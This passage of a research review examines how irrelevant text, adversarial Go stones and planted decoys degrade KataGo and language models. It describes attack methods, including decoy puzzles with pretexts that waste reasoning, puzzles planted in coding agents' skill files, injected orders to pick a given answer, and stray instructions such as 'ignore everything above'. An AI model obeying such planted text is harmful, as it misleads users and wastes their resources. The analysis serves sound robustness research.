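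An earlier stage of the adversary's training comes closer to a test of distraction. About 40% of the way through, its attack relied on bait: many single stones that KataGo could capture at once, scattered around a large KataGo group that was short of liberties. This version should have done well if bait made the attack work. It beat KataGo without search but won almost no games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. One early, weak version of KataGo often captured the bait, and some of those captures happened to save the large group. The later attack, which beats strong searches, uses less bait and more loops. The comparison isn't controlled, since the later adversary had also trained for longer.

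The clearest evidence comes from positions with no play elsewhere on the board. Wang and colleagues constructed a simple board with few available moves and a ring of stones that was already dead. They swapped the colours of neighbouring stones, which broke the ring but left the score, the best moves and every group's liberties the same. Many versions of KataGo's network, running without search, evaluated the two boards very differently.

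This test removed the decoy but kept the threat, and the error remained. No move could have saved the ring, so there was no vital move to overlook.

KataGo may fail to detect the danger even in games it wins. The team's analyst looked at ten such games. In four, the adversary had a chance to capture the ring but didn't take it. In the other six, KataGo broke through the surrounding stones, but its moves were typically also consistent with routinely finishing off a won game.

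### Liberties counted more than once

David Wu, who created KataGo, suggests that the error comes from how KataGo's network counts a group's liberties. The network is convolutional, so each layer combines the information at every point on the board with information from its immediate neighbours. Information about a distant stone has to travel point by point, through many layers. Wu suggests that the network counts liberties by passing running totals along the group's stones. At each stone, it takes the total from the eastern neighbour, adds any liberty of the stone's own and passes the result west.

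In a group that branches but never closes on itself, each total eventually reaches an end and the sum is correct. In a ring, the totals keep going round and pick up the same liberties again, so a ring with six liberties might count as having twelve after two circuits and eighteen after three. A group with that many liberties would be very hard to capture. luigi's *Ars Technica article about go* quotes another version, in which Wu compares the method to walking along the group in every direction and counting until the group runs out.

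A correct method would have to track which stones it had already counted, which is harder to learn. Wu estimates that large rings in real danger occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, so training did little to teach the network this method. Small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, are common and cause no trouble.

The explainer expressed doubt that this fully explained the error, since KataGo correctly solves simpler problems in which a group surrounds some of its own liberties. Wu answered that this supports his account, because KataGo solves those problems when there is no large ring and fails when there is one, so the ring must be the deciding factor. He also edited many of the positions that KataGo got wrong, and the error went away when he broke the ring but kept the inner group surrounded. Three independently built programs (Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo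 and MiniGo) made the same mistake when he tried them on test positions.

In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, RobertJasiek asked how anyone could know what a network has learned about groups without taking it apart. Wu replied that his account was "not proven", but that he had more evidence than the program's moves. KataGo's network also predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, which shows whether it predicts that a particular group will survive. When Wu added or removed liberties, eyes and connections one at a time, the large error appeared when a connection closed the ring. Elsewhere he said he was over 70% confident in the general explanation.

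Wang and colleagues looked for the error inside the network, which has about forty layers. They compared pairs of positions that differed by as little as one stone, where the ring was closed in one position and broken or incomplete in the other. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel holds a value for every point on the board. At layer 26, a few channels differed strongly between the two positions, but layer 25 showed no comparable pattern. As a check, they altered a position in which the ring was already broken, and those channels no longer stood out.

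The same channels changed when KataGo's developers trained it on positions with rings, which is stronger evidence of their link to the weakness than the first comparison alone. But the researchers caution that the error may not start in layer 26, because the retrained network begins to differ from the original in earlier layers. The measurements show that the network responds to the ring itself, but not that it counts liberties. They therefore support Wu's evidence about when the error occurs more than his explanation of how it happens.

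### How far ahead the search can see

Pippen, another contributor to RobertJasiek's thread, suggested that humans could exploit the horizon problem by making the game so complex that a program can't search far enough ahead. By this explanation, KataGo would lose to the loop attack because the capture is too many moves ahead for its search to reach. The attack would then resemble Berliner's chess examples, in which the loss was real but too many moves away for the program to find.

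There is some evidence that a larger search budget helps KataGo find winning moves it had missed. An analyst working with Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. The team then had KataGo search these positions again with larger budgets. At 500,000 visits, it ranked a winning move first in eight of the ten.

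The adversary's traps were also longer when KataGo searched more. In 25 of the adversary's wins against KataGo at the lower search level, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win. In 25 wins against KataGo with ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. The difference is statistically significant, though the adversary in the second set of games had trained for longer.

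But a search horizon can't explain why breaking the ring corrects the evaluation. On the constructed board, the swapped stones changed only the shape of the group. The liberties and the best moves stayed the same, so the capture was no nearer than before.

The distance to the capture matters because the network misevaluates rings. If it scores a doomed ring as safe until just before the capture, the search has to follow a line almost to the capture before any score reflects the danger. A longer trap therefore takes more visits to detect. This fits Wu's remarks in the thread about KataGo's retraining. He said the newest network had improved mostly in positions a few moves from the capture, and he expected the learning to spread back to earlier positions over successive versions.

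The loop attack is therefore a case of misjudgement, while the losing moves that Lan and colleagues produced with added stones are better described as diversion. Nobody seems to have published visit counts from games with the loop attack. They might still look like diversion, because a network that rates a ring as safe will probably give a low prior to any move that defends it. But the search would then be neglecting the defending move because of the misjudgement, and giving that move more visits would help only if the search went deep enough to correct the network's evaluation.

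## Controlled tests with irrelevant text

Lan and colleagues needed a strong Go program to check that their added stones made no difference. Irrelevance is easier to ensure with text, because a researcher can write a sentence that has no bearing on the question. In the experiments in this section, researchers add irrelevant material themselves, with no attacker involved, and measure how much accuracy falls. In the better designs, they change one thing at a time to find the cause.

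*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GSM-IC, an early test that adds one irrelevant sentence to grade-school arithmetic problems. A common mistake was to use the number from that sentence in the calculation. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 did especially badly when the sentence mentioned someone from the problem. For every problem of more than two steps, it got at least one version with such a sentence wrong.

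In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) designed a test, GSM-DC, to vary the number of distractors. Each problem starts as a graph. The points are quantities, such as the number of meat markets on a campus, and the links are relations between them, such as "four times as many as". One chain of links leads to the answer. The researchers then attach quantities that the answer doesn't depend on, and turn the whole graph into sentences in shuffled order.

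Yang and colleagues gave six models problems with 1 to 15 distractors. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta got every step right 43% of the time with one distractor and 19% with fifteen. GPT-4.1 fell from 26% to 2%. Accuracy on the final answer also fell but stayed higher. Accuracy fell more steeply on longer problems. The researchers describe the error rate as growing with a power of the number of distractors, and for Grok-3-Beta the exponent rises from about 0.11 on two-step problems to 0.49 on five-step ones. The larger exponent can't hold over the whole range, because it would nearly quadruple the initial 57% error rate, taking it above 100%.

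Because the graph shows which quantities the answer requires, a program can also check whether a model calculated any it didn't need. A solution fails if it includes an unneeded quantity or leaves out a needed one, and more solutions failed as the distractors increased. This check comes close to measuring where the model directed its processing. For example, a model that calculates the number of seafood shops when the question is about meat markets has used reasoning on a distractor, even if its answer is right.

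GSM-DC is therefore fairly good evidence of diversion, but its check doesn't separate solutions that took a detour from those that missed a step. Each distractor also makes the problem longer, and the test has no version with neutral filler of the same length.

### Length without distracting content

Du and colleagues designed their experiments to fill the second gap. They put the facts at the start of the input, the question at the end and filler in between. The four tasks were adding three variables, solving school arithmetic problems, answering general-knowledge questions and writing short programs. The first filler was a collection of essays by the investor Paul Graham.

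To check that the models could still find the facts, the researchers asked them to recite the facts and the question word for word. With a 30,000-token input, Llama-3.1-8B did this perfectly for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge questions, yet its accuracy on those questions fell by 24.2 points. But the model recited the facts in a separate request, so it may still have given them too little weight when solving the problem.

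Llama's score on the sums fell 59 points with about 7,000 tokens of essays and 48 points with 30,000 tokens of blank space. The content of the essays must therefore have done harm beyond their length, and that extra harm could be diversion. But the masked filler described earlier did about as much harm as blank space, so dilution isn't needed to explain the harm from blank space, at least for this model and task.

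Masking may itself lower scores. On the programming task, Llama lost 19.4 points with blank space and 50 with masked filler, although masking should have removed whatever distraction the blanks caused. Llama's training probably included few gaps like those that masking leaves.

Distance between the facts and the question doesn't fully explain the drop either. When the researchers put all the blank space first and kept the facts right next to the question, Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral-7B up to 17. The models could attend to the blanks in this test, so dilution may have contributed.

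Du and colleagues improved Mistral's accuracy by having it copy out the relevant facts and then solve the problem from that copy alone. On school arithmetic problems with 26,250 tokens of essays added as filler, accuracy rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. Removing the filler can help whether its content or its length did the harm, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two.

The larger models lost much less. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school arithmetic, 3.1 on programming and 1 on general knowledge. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 on arithmetic. The study also reports a loss of 67.6 points for Claude on general knowledge, but it gives Claude identical figures on two other, quite different tasks, so that set of results may contain an error.

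Input length may matter more when a question requires several facts. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, compared SQuAD, where one passage contains the answer, with HotpotQA, where the model must combine facts from different passages. They kept a window of up to 256 tokens around the answer and added passages from other questions until the input reached 2,048 tokens. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 30.5% on HotpotQA, but only from 63.5% to 57% on SQuAD.

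They explain this by dilution. If attention on the evidence is proportional to the evidence's share of the text, that attention falls to an eighth, and a question that needs two pieces of evidence is affected twice. This explanation greatly overpredicts the harm, since accuracy on SQuAD fell by only about a tenth of its starting value.

The design allows another explanation, which is that the input may lack a fact the model needs. Suppose a question asks where the director of a certain film was born. One passage names the director and another gives the birthplace, but the window around the answer may contain only the birthplace. If the input contains nothing else, the model can guess that this birthplace is the answer. Once passages about other people are added, the model can't tell which person directed the film. More attention to the right passage wouldn't help, because the passage that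 names the director is no longer in the input.

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models on a more realistic task, answering questions about a user's past chats. Every model did better when it received only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens, than when it received the full history of about 113,000. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, replied that the history didn't give the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, when it did. Chroma sells retrieval software, so it has an interest in showing that long inputs are unreliable. The test also changes several things at once, because the full histories are longer, sometimes contain hard distractors, and make the model search for the relevant parts.

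### Text that resembles the answer

Another Chroma experiment separated the effect of resemblance from the effect of length. The researchers hid a sentence in a long text. It said that the best writing tip the writer got from a college classmate was to write every week. They then added up to four distractors that closely resembled it, such as a tip from a college professor to write every day. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop was larger in longer texts.

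When distractors were present, GPT models often gave a confident wrong answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to respond that they couldn't find an answer. Two of the four distractors appeared in wrong answers more often than the others. This pattern is consistent with either capture or misjudgement, since a model could read both the distractor and the correct sentence and still choose the distractor.

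Chroma also shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text without changing its length or vocabulary. All 18 models found the hidden sentence more easily in the shuffled text than in the original essays. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a stray sentence should stand out in a coherent essay. They have no explanation, but the result shows that length isn't the only thing that affects performance.

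In the experiment described earlier, Gao and colleagues measured how the harm grows with the amount of such text by replacing neutral filler with hard distractors while keeping the total length the same. They found the distractors by keyword search and used a second model to remove those that contained the answer in any form. In most combinations of model and question set, accuracy fell steeply over the first 10% and then levelled off.

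Since length was constant, this is good evidence that resemblance does harm. The researchers' explanation is that a few hard distractors take most of the attention. To test it, they measured attention scores in the Llama-3.1-8B heads that do most of the retrieval. The relevant passage scored 7 to 10 higher than the easy filler but only 2 to 3 higher than the hard distractors. The average gap between the two kinds of distractor was 5.83, which means a hard token gets about 340 times as much attention weight as an easy one. If hard distractors made up 10% of the distractor text, they would get about 97% of the weight that goes to distractors.

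Their filtering experiments fit this explanation less well. Each began with about 131,000 tokens. In one, 80% of the distractor text was hard and 20% was random Wikipedia passages, and the researchers gradually removed the hard text. In the other, 20% was hard and 80% was random, and they removed the random text. Until the input shrank to 47,000 tokens, the two methods raised accuracy by nearly the same amount. Gao and colleagues conclude that filtering helps mainly because it shortens the input.

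Removing hard passages and removing random passages raised accuracy about equally, which is surprising given the amount of hard text in each experiment. If hard distractors dominate, removing hard passages should have given the relevant passage about five times as much weight, because it cut the hard text from about 105,000 tokens to 21,000. Removing random passages should hardly have changed the weight, because the hard text stayed at about 26,000 tokens throughout.

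At 27,000 tokens, accuracy was clearly higher when nearly all the distractors were random than when nearly all were hard. Random passages might compete for attention more strongly than the repeated sentence about grass and sky that the researchers used to measure the gap, but this result suggests that they don't compete as strongly as hard ones, which leaves the equal gains unexplained. A small amount of similar text probably does harm that looks like diversion, and a long input probably does further harm that competition with similar text doesn't explain. This further harm fits what Du and colleagues found with masked filler.

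The same experiment suggests that removing most of the hard distractors is not enough. The two methods diverged only as the share of hard text in one of them approached zero, a level that Gao and colleagues think a real search system would rarely reach.

The harm done by text that resembles the question also depends on the task. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same questions with a random document, a random chat history or a hard distractor that a language model had written for that question. On MuSiQue, where the model combines facts from several documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 87.3% to 85% with random documents and to 37.4% with hard distractors. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, it fell from 87.7% to 81.3% with random documents and to 83.2% with hard distractors. A misleading passage seems to do the most damage when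 the model has to take its answer from the text.

Lee and colleagues also report that random text alone can make a model give more biased answers, citing a fall from 94% to 60.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on a test of social bias. But their table lists 60.5% as the score with hard distractors, and the score with random documents was 90%.

Related text can help a model answer correctly. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B the opening "In Argentina, people speak the language of", which it tended to complete with "love" or "football". When they put a sentence about Russian being the main language of Russia first, the model switched to "Spanish". The added sentence showed what kind of answer the prompt called for without containing the answer itself. Unrelated or random text slightly lowered the score of the correct word in most of the models they tested.

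### Stable averages and unstable answers

A model can keep its average accuracy while many of its answers change. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of words formed from random letters before questions from four benchmarks. They ran each question 20 times without these words and 20 times with them, using ten different texts. The models wrote no reasoning tokens, or as few as their settings allowed.

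For each question, the researchers calculated how much the added text changed the model's chance of answering correctly. They then averaged the size of these changes, treating gains and losses alike, and separately averaged the losses on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. The table gives results on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy without added text | Change in average accuracy | Average size of change per question | Average loss, worst tenth of questions |
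|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

Chance alone would produce some of this. A model that gets a question right 12 times out of 20 may get it right only 9 times in the next 20 with nothing added, and picking out the worst tenth of questions favors those that dropped through bad luck. The researchers estimated this effect by drawing both groups of answers from the runs without added text, and subtracted it from the last two columns. The correction reduced GPT-5.5's loss on the worst tenth from 20.6 points to 10, so about half of the apparent damage was due to chance.

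The rest appears to be real, because when they split the runs in half at random, the changes in one half predicted those in the other, with an average correlation of 0.73 on MMLU-Pro. Different models changed their answers on different questions, with an average correlation of zero between models, so the cause isn't simply that some questions are badly worded. A model's own uncertainty modestly predicted which answers would change, but not whether they would improve.

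These changes don't look much like diversion. If the made-up words drew processing away from the question, accuracy should mostly fall, but gains and losses nearly cancelled out for most models. Even ten tokens of made-up words had a noticeable effect, and that is too little text to dilute the question much. In GPT-5.4, ten tokens and 10,000 tokens mostly affected different questions (correlation 0.08).

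A simpler explanation is that almost any change to the input can change an answer the model was unsure of. Comparing irrelevant text with other harmless edits, such as rewording the question, would test this. If both changed about as many answers, the text's irrelevance would explain little of the effect. More processing also reduced the effect for GPT-4.1, whose average change per question on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 points to 1.3 when it wrote out its steps before answering.

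### Which effects have shrunk in newer models

The average loss from unrelated text has become very small in some models released in 2026. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks. This isn't exactly comparable with Du and colleagues' results for Llama and Mistral, because the made-up words came before the whole question and never separated it from its facts. But those two models lost far more than 0.9 points even when the facts and question were next to each other.

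Irrelevant text still lowers some newer models' accuracy on harder problems. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) placed a long extract from Shakespeare's plays ahead of 400 olympiad mathematics problems and let the models reason at length.

| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy, after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens, after Shakespeare |
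|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

All five models wrote less reasoning, which is the opposite of exhaustion, where the decoy uses up the budget. When the researchers read the reasoning of an older model, Qwen3-32B, on easier problems, the only mentions of the plays they found were brief remarks that they were irrelevant. The model reached its first answer almost as late as usual, then did much less checking.

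To find out whether the added text caused this, Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that Qwen3-32B had nearly finished, cut off the last 64 tokens and had the model write them again. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time with no irrelevant text in the prompt and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of it. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the irrelevant text must have caused the difference. The irrelevant text also made the model more confident. When asked to rate the same partial solutions, the model gave the highest confidence score to 41% of them without the irrelevant text and 85% with it.

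None of the four mechanisms in this report predicts such a result. The irrelevant text does harm without diversion, at least as far as the written reasoning shows. The model does less work on the problem but doesn't shift that work to the distractor.

The researchers then made two models check their work again. Gemma 4's accuracy rose from 67% to 68.3% with the plays still in the prompt, and to 71.8% with the plays removed, close to its original 72.7%. Qwen3.5 recovered only part of its lost accuracy with the plays removed, reaching 69.3% compared with 74.5% originally.

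This shortening may be weaker in the GPT models. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found that GPT-5.5, at high reasoning effort on MMLU-Pro, wrote an average of 522 reasoning tokens without the made-up words and 516 with them, while GPT-5.4 wrote slightly more with them. In the same test, gpt-oss-120b cut its reasoning from 2,041 tokens to 1,631, but its score fell by only 0.4 points. These questions take far less reasoning than olympiad problems, so the models had less checking to cut.

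It is harder to tell whether distractors that resemble relevant text have become less harmful. Chroma, Gao and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues all tested hard distractors on models from 2025 or earlier. Good results with made-up words or Shakespeare don't answer the question, because such text is easy to recognise as irrelevant.

### Why average results say little about an attacker

All of these experiments average over texts that nobody chose for their effect on a particular model and question. An attacker can try many texts and keep the most damaging one. Suppose each text had an independent 2% chance of spoiling an answer. An average-case test would show a loss of about 2 percentage points, but an attacker who could try 100 texts would have an 87% chance of finding at least one that worked. In practice, some questions are much more fragile than others, so the attacker's chances would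 be better on those and worse on the rest.

Go provides a real example of this gap. Nearly all the stones that Lan and colleagues tried were harmless, but by searching they found one that defeated KataGo's network in most games.

Even the losses on the worst tenth of questions understate what an attacker could do, because Zhang, Koyejo and Yang average them over ten texts per question, and an attacker needs only the most damaging one. Their results also suggest that testing on one model would be a poor guide to another, since different models fail on different questions. But when they gave GPT-5.4 different kinds of irrelevant text, including web pages and unrelated questions, the effects on individual questions were partly similar across the kinds. An attacker who could query the target model could therefore first look for questions it tends to get wrong when irrelevant text is added.

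An attacker can also write text that these experiments deliberately exclude, such as a false answer to the exact question or instructions to the model. Gao and colleagues used ordinary encyclopedia text as distractors and removed passages containing the answer.

Some of the measured harm would be hard for an attacker to reproduce, though. In a 128,000-token input, 10% is roughly a hundred passages of the length Gao and colleagues used, and someone who controls a single web page may not be able to insert that many. Chroma's experiment is closer to what that attacker could do, since one misleading sentence lowered accuracy.

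## Attacks that plant distractor text and decoy tasks

An attacker can search for irrelevant text that causes errors, plant a problem for the model to solve, or add an instruction to give a particular answer, though following such an instruction is not in itself diversion.

### Irrelevant text chosen for the harm it does

In *Breaking Focus*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) automated the search for distractor text. Their method searches a tree of possible additions to a question for text that fits the subject but has no bearing on the answer. The paper reports that these additions lowered leading models' performance on four sets of questions by about 45% on average.

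Like Lan and colleagues' results with Go stones, that figure measures the harm an attacker can find by searching, not the harm irrelevant text typically does. The models answered correctly without the added text, so Huang and colleagues conclude that they had the knowledge but could not ignore the distractor. That failure fits either capture or misjudgement. A search like this also needs a strict check that the added text leaves the right answer unchanged, because text that makes a question ambiguous will produce apparent errors.

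An attack that takes less effort adds the same irrelevant sentence to every question. Kumar and colleagues cite a finding by Rajeev and colleagues that this more than tripled a reasoning model's odds of answering wrongly. In a small comparison that Kumar and colleagues ran themselves, the attack cut the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 from 100% to 80%.

Some attacks target language models that judge which of two answers is better. In *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) had a judge choose, then added a fluent paragraph about favourite foods to the answer it had ranked lower and asked it to choose again. The judges then agreed much less often with people who had compared the original answers. Agreement also fell when the researchers padded the lower-ranked answer with redundant sentences or changed its emotional tone.

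The food paragraph, which the researchers call a distraction attack, may instead cause misjudgement by making the answer longer. A judge that lost track of the answers would choose more or less at random. One judge, Mistral-7B, agreed with people on only 58% of programming questions before any attack, so random choices would have lowered its agreement by about eight points. A larger drop would mean that the judge had come to prefer the answer with the irrelevant paragraph. Length could explain that preference, since earlier studies found that language-model judges favour long answers.

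### Problems that waste reasoning

Most of the puzzles in *OverThink* are small planning problems in which the model must calculate the value of being in each of several states. Kumar and colleagues found that the best decoys have many small steps that a model can check, which leads it to backtrack repeatedly. In some tests, they also had a language model rewrite a puzzle and kept the versions that produced the most reasoning.

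One general-purpose puzzle was tried on nine models. The table shows results for six of those models on SQuAD, where a short passage contains the answer, and on murder mysteries, where the model must combine clues from a long story.

| Model | Growth in reasoning, SQuAD | Accuracy, SQuAD | Growth in reasoning, mysteries | Accuracy, mysteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 46 times | 100% → 100% | 6 times | 74% → 72% |
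| Gemini 2.5 | 39 times | 97% → 97% | 5 times | 58% → 66% |
| Grok | 27 times | 100% → 90% | 11 times | 78% → 72% |
| GPT-5 | 20 times | 100% → 99% | 6 times | 80% → 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 times | 100% → 100% | 2 times | 58% → 52% |
| Claude 3.7 | 20 times | 97% → 98% | 3 times | 80% → 66% |

The growth factors depend heavily on how much reasoning the original question needs. The puzzle added about 7,300 tokens to o1's reasoning on SQuAD and 6,400 on the mysteries, but o1 normally used 160 tokens for a SQuAD question and 1,300 for a mystery.

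The answers on SQuAD mostly stayed correct, which makes the attack hard for users to notice. On the mysteries, accuracy fell by an average of 5.6 percentage points, with declines in eight of the nine models. Each model was tested on only about 50 mysteries, so a six-point drop means about three fewer correct answers and is weak evidence by itself. But the consistency across models suggests that the puzzle reduces accuracy somewhat when the answer depends on combining clues.

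Puzzles that fit the subject of the surrounding article worked better. An optimised puzzle of this kind lengthened GPT-5's reasoning on another set of factual questions from about 560 tokens to 15,500, while the model's accuracy stayed at 86%. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning grew 23-fold, and its accuracy fell from 90% to 80%.

Decoy puzzles also transfer between models. Puzzles optimised on o1 increased DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 12-fold, slightly more than puzzles optimised on DeepSeek-R1 itself. Meaningless words made different models fail on different questions, so an attacker needs to know less about the target model when planting a puzzle.

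**A decoy puzzle often needs a pretext to work.** Kumar and colleagues found that models tended to ignore a puzzle when the text told them to solve it silently but gave no reason. The successful versions supplied a pretext, such as making a small detail of the answer depend on the solution. The model therefore wastes reasoning on the puzzle only after it accepts a planted instruction.

*Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) similarly found that arbitrary text in a scene didn't reliably slow down models that interpret what a robot sees. The text had to make the task seem to require more reasoning, and the strongest versions combined several demands, including an explicit instruction to reason.

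Kumar and colleagues also planted puzzles in material that coding agents read. The agents' programs passed every test, but the agents wrote more reasoning tokens than usual. OpenCode, running the model Kimi K2.6, wrote 10 to 13 times as many, and Codex, running GPT-5.4, wrote about four times as many. Some agents also created extra files to solve the puzzle.

Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.5, wrote 2.8 times as many reasoning tokens when the puzzle was in a skill file, but only 1.1 times as many when it was in ordinary code. A skill file tells an agent how to do a type of task, and the agent is supposed to follow it, so this difference suggests that the apparent authority of the text matters. The other two agents showed much smaller differences between types of file.

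The newer models wrote more reasoning tokens under attack than the older ones. Claude Fable 5 wrote about 3,900, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7, and GPT-5 wrote 3,600, compared with 2,180 for o3-mini. Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer generations are more vulnerable. This seems right for the two OpenAI models, since both wrote about 560 tokens without the attack. But a model could also write more tokens under attack because it reasons longer about everything.

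### Stray instructions with no attacker

Documents given to a model often contain instructions meant for someone else. A draft may include an editor's note to rewrite a paragraph, and text copied from a web page may include a label about output formats. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Helpfulness*, built a test called DistractionIF from such material. Each item gives the model one task, such as translating a document or extracting names from it, and the document contains three stray instructions. The model passes only if it does the task, uses the right format and ignores all three.

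Larger models often did worse. In the Qwen3 family, without reasoning, the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) passed 66% of the items and the largest (235 billion) passed 37.6%. If a shortage of processing explained the failures, larger models should have done better. Dilution should also be slight, because the documents are only a few hundred characters long. Su and colleagues suggest that larger models read more structure into a document and mistake a stray note for a requirement of the task.

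To support this explanation, they measured each model's perplexity, or how unexpected a text is to the model, on answers that ignored the stray instructions and on answers that followed them. The smallest model's perplexity was 2.24 times as high for the answers that followed the instructions. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 1.30.

But Qwen3-235B wrote the bad answers and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the good ones. Larger Qwen models may assign the bad answers higher probability because the text resembles their own writing, regardless of how those answers handle the stray instructions. This makes the narrowing gap weak evidence for the proposed cause, but it doesn't affect the pass rates.

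Reasoning lowered the scores of Qwen3 models that use their whole network for every token and have up to about 32 billion parameters, but it raised the scores of three models that use only part of their network for each token. The researchers caution that they can't fully separate the effect of this design difference from that of size. Newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, generally scored better than the rest, but none was fully reliable.

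The pool of more than 40 stray instructions includes orders to ignore everything above and false claims of top priority, both standard in prompt injection. The scores therefore reflect both accidental interference and something close to an attack.

### Decoy problems combined with an order

In the distractor injection study, Zhang and colleagues combined a decoy problem with an instruction that conflicted with the model's task. On a multiple-choice test, for example, the instruction was to choose a particular option regardless of the question. The decoys were competition mathematics, programming tasks, logic puzzles, bracket matching and simple arithmetic.

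The study's most useful comparison is with orders that have no decoy problem attached. The researchers planted these in four ordinary injection styles and averaged the results. If diversion causes the failures, adding a decoy problem should make them considerably worse.

The table gives accuracy on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, and on a tool-use test, where the model must call the right functions over several steps. The decoy is a competition mathematics problem.

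| Model | Knowledge, no attack | Knowledge, decoy and order | Knowledge, plain order | Tool use, no attack | Tool use, decoy and order | Tool use, plain order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.0% | 88.2% | 88.9% | 55.3% | 53.2% | 53.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | under 1% | under 1% | 49.8% | 22.3% | 46.2% |
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 63.2% | 45.2% | 50.4% | 32.9% | 21.0% | 33.8% |
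| Qwen-3-4B | 80.3% | 17.8% | 15.3% | 56.4% | 42.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84.0% | 3.45% | 1.56% | 55.6% | 43.0% | 55.4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-mini | 74.9% | 11.3% | 13.1% | 28.0% | 18.8% | 21.9% |

On the knowledge test, the decoy made almost no difference. The six models lost an average of about 54 points with or without it, counting scores under 1% as zero. When the models had to judge which of two answers was better, the average loss was 53 points with the decoy and 52 without it. On a set of mathematics problems, the attack did more harm without the decoy, with an average loss of 64 points compared with 53.

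Much of the accuracy lost in this study is probably due to obedience, and only part of it to diversion. Both versions of the attack contain an order, and obeying it is enough to explain the wrong answers. The equal losses don't prove that both versions work the same way, since a model could obey the plain order but be distracted by the decoy problem.

*OverThink* suggests the same. Its puzzles don't include an order to answer incorrectly, and DeepSeek-R1 still answered every SQuAD question correctly while writing 20 times as much reasoning. The two studies use different questions and puzzles, so this is not a controlled comparison. A better test would plant the same problem with and without the order.

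The study's measure of distraction doesn't separate obedience from diversion, because a language model labelled a response as distracted if it either followed the planted order or spent tokens on the decoy problem. On the knowledge test, 99.8% of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was labelled as distracted under the plain order, which contained no decoy problem.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's loss on the knowledge test is harder to explain. Its accuracy fell by about ten points with both the competition problem and the plain order, but fewer than 0.3% of its responses were labeled as distracted with the first and none with the second. Unless the labeling was inaccurate, neither obeying the decoy nor spending time on it explains the drop.

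### Where the decoy adds harm

Tool use gives better evidence of diversion, because the average loss was 13 points with the competition problem but only 2 with the plain order. Zhang and colleagues suggest that tool use depends on structured instructions that a planted order can't easily override. If so, the plain order mostly fails, which makes the harm from the competition problem easier to see.

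The number of tokens the models wrote supports this. On tool use, DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 533 tokens with the plain order and scored 46.2%. With an arithmetic decoy it wrote 1,086 and scored 38.4%, with the competition problem it wrote 3,343 and scored 22.3%, and with a programming task it wrote 3,994 and scored 9.2%. Accuracy tended to fall as the model wrote more, though the other two decoys don't fit the trend perfectly. The two Qwen models and DeepSeek-Llama-8B showed a similar tendency.

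On the knowledge test, simple arithmetic decoys harmed DeepSeek-R1 as much as competition mathematics did, although the model produced only a third as many tokens. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a decoy's difficulty is not the main factor. That seems right for the knowledge test, where a model that obeyed the decoy would get the same result whichever decoy was used, but their tool-use results suggest that longer decoys can do more harm.

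Exhaustion also seems likely in a test of how well models follow formatting and other instructions. With a programming decoy, DeepSeek-Llama-8B's average output rose from 2,110 tokens to 28,718, and its accuracy fell from 56.4% to 10.2%, compared with 53.3% under the plain order. The limit was 32,768 tokens, so many responses probably reached it before finishing. However, only 4% of the reasoning was labeled as distracted, so there is some doubt about whether the model spent those tokens on the decoy.

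The attack also cut accuracy more the later it appeared in the prompt, by an average of 60.4% at the end, 52.5% in the middle and 48.7% at the start. This fits either explanation, because a model might give more attention to the last text in the prompt or treat it as the latest instruction.

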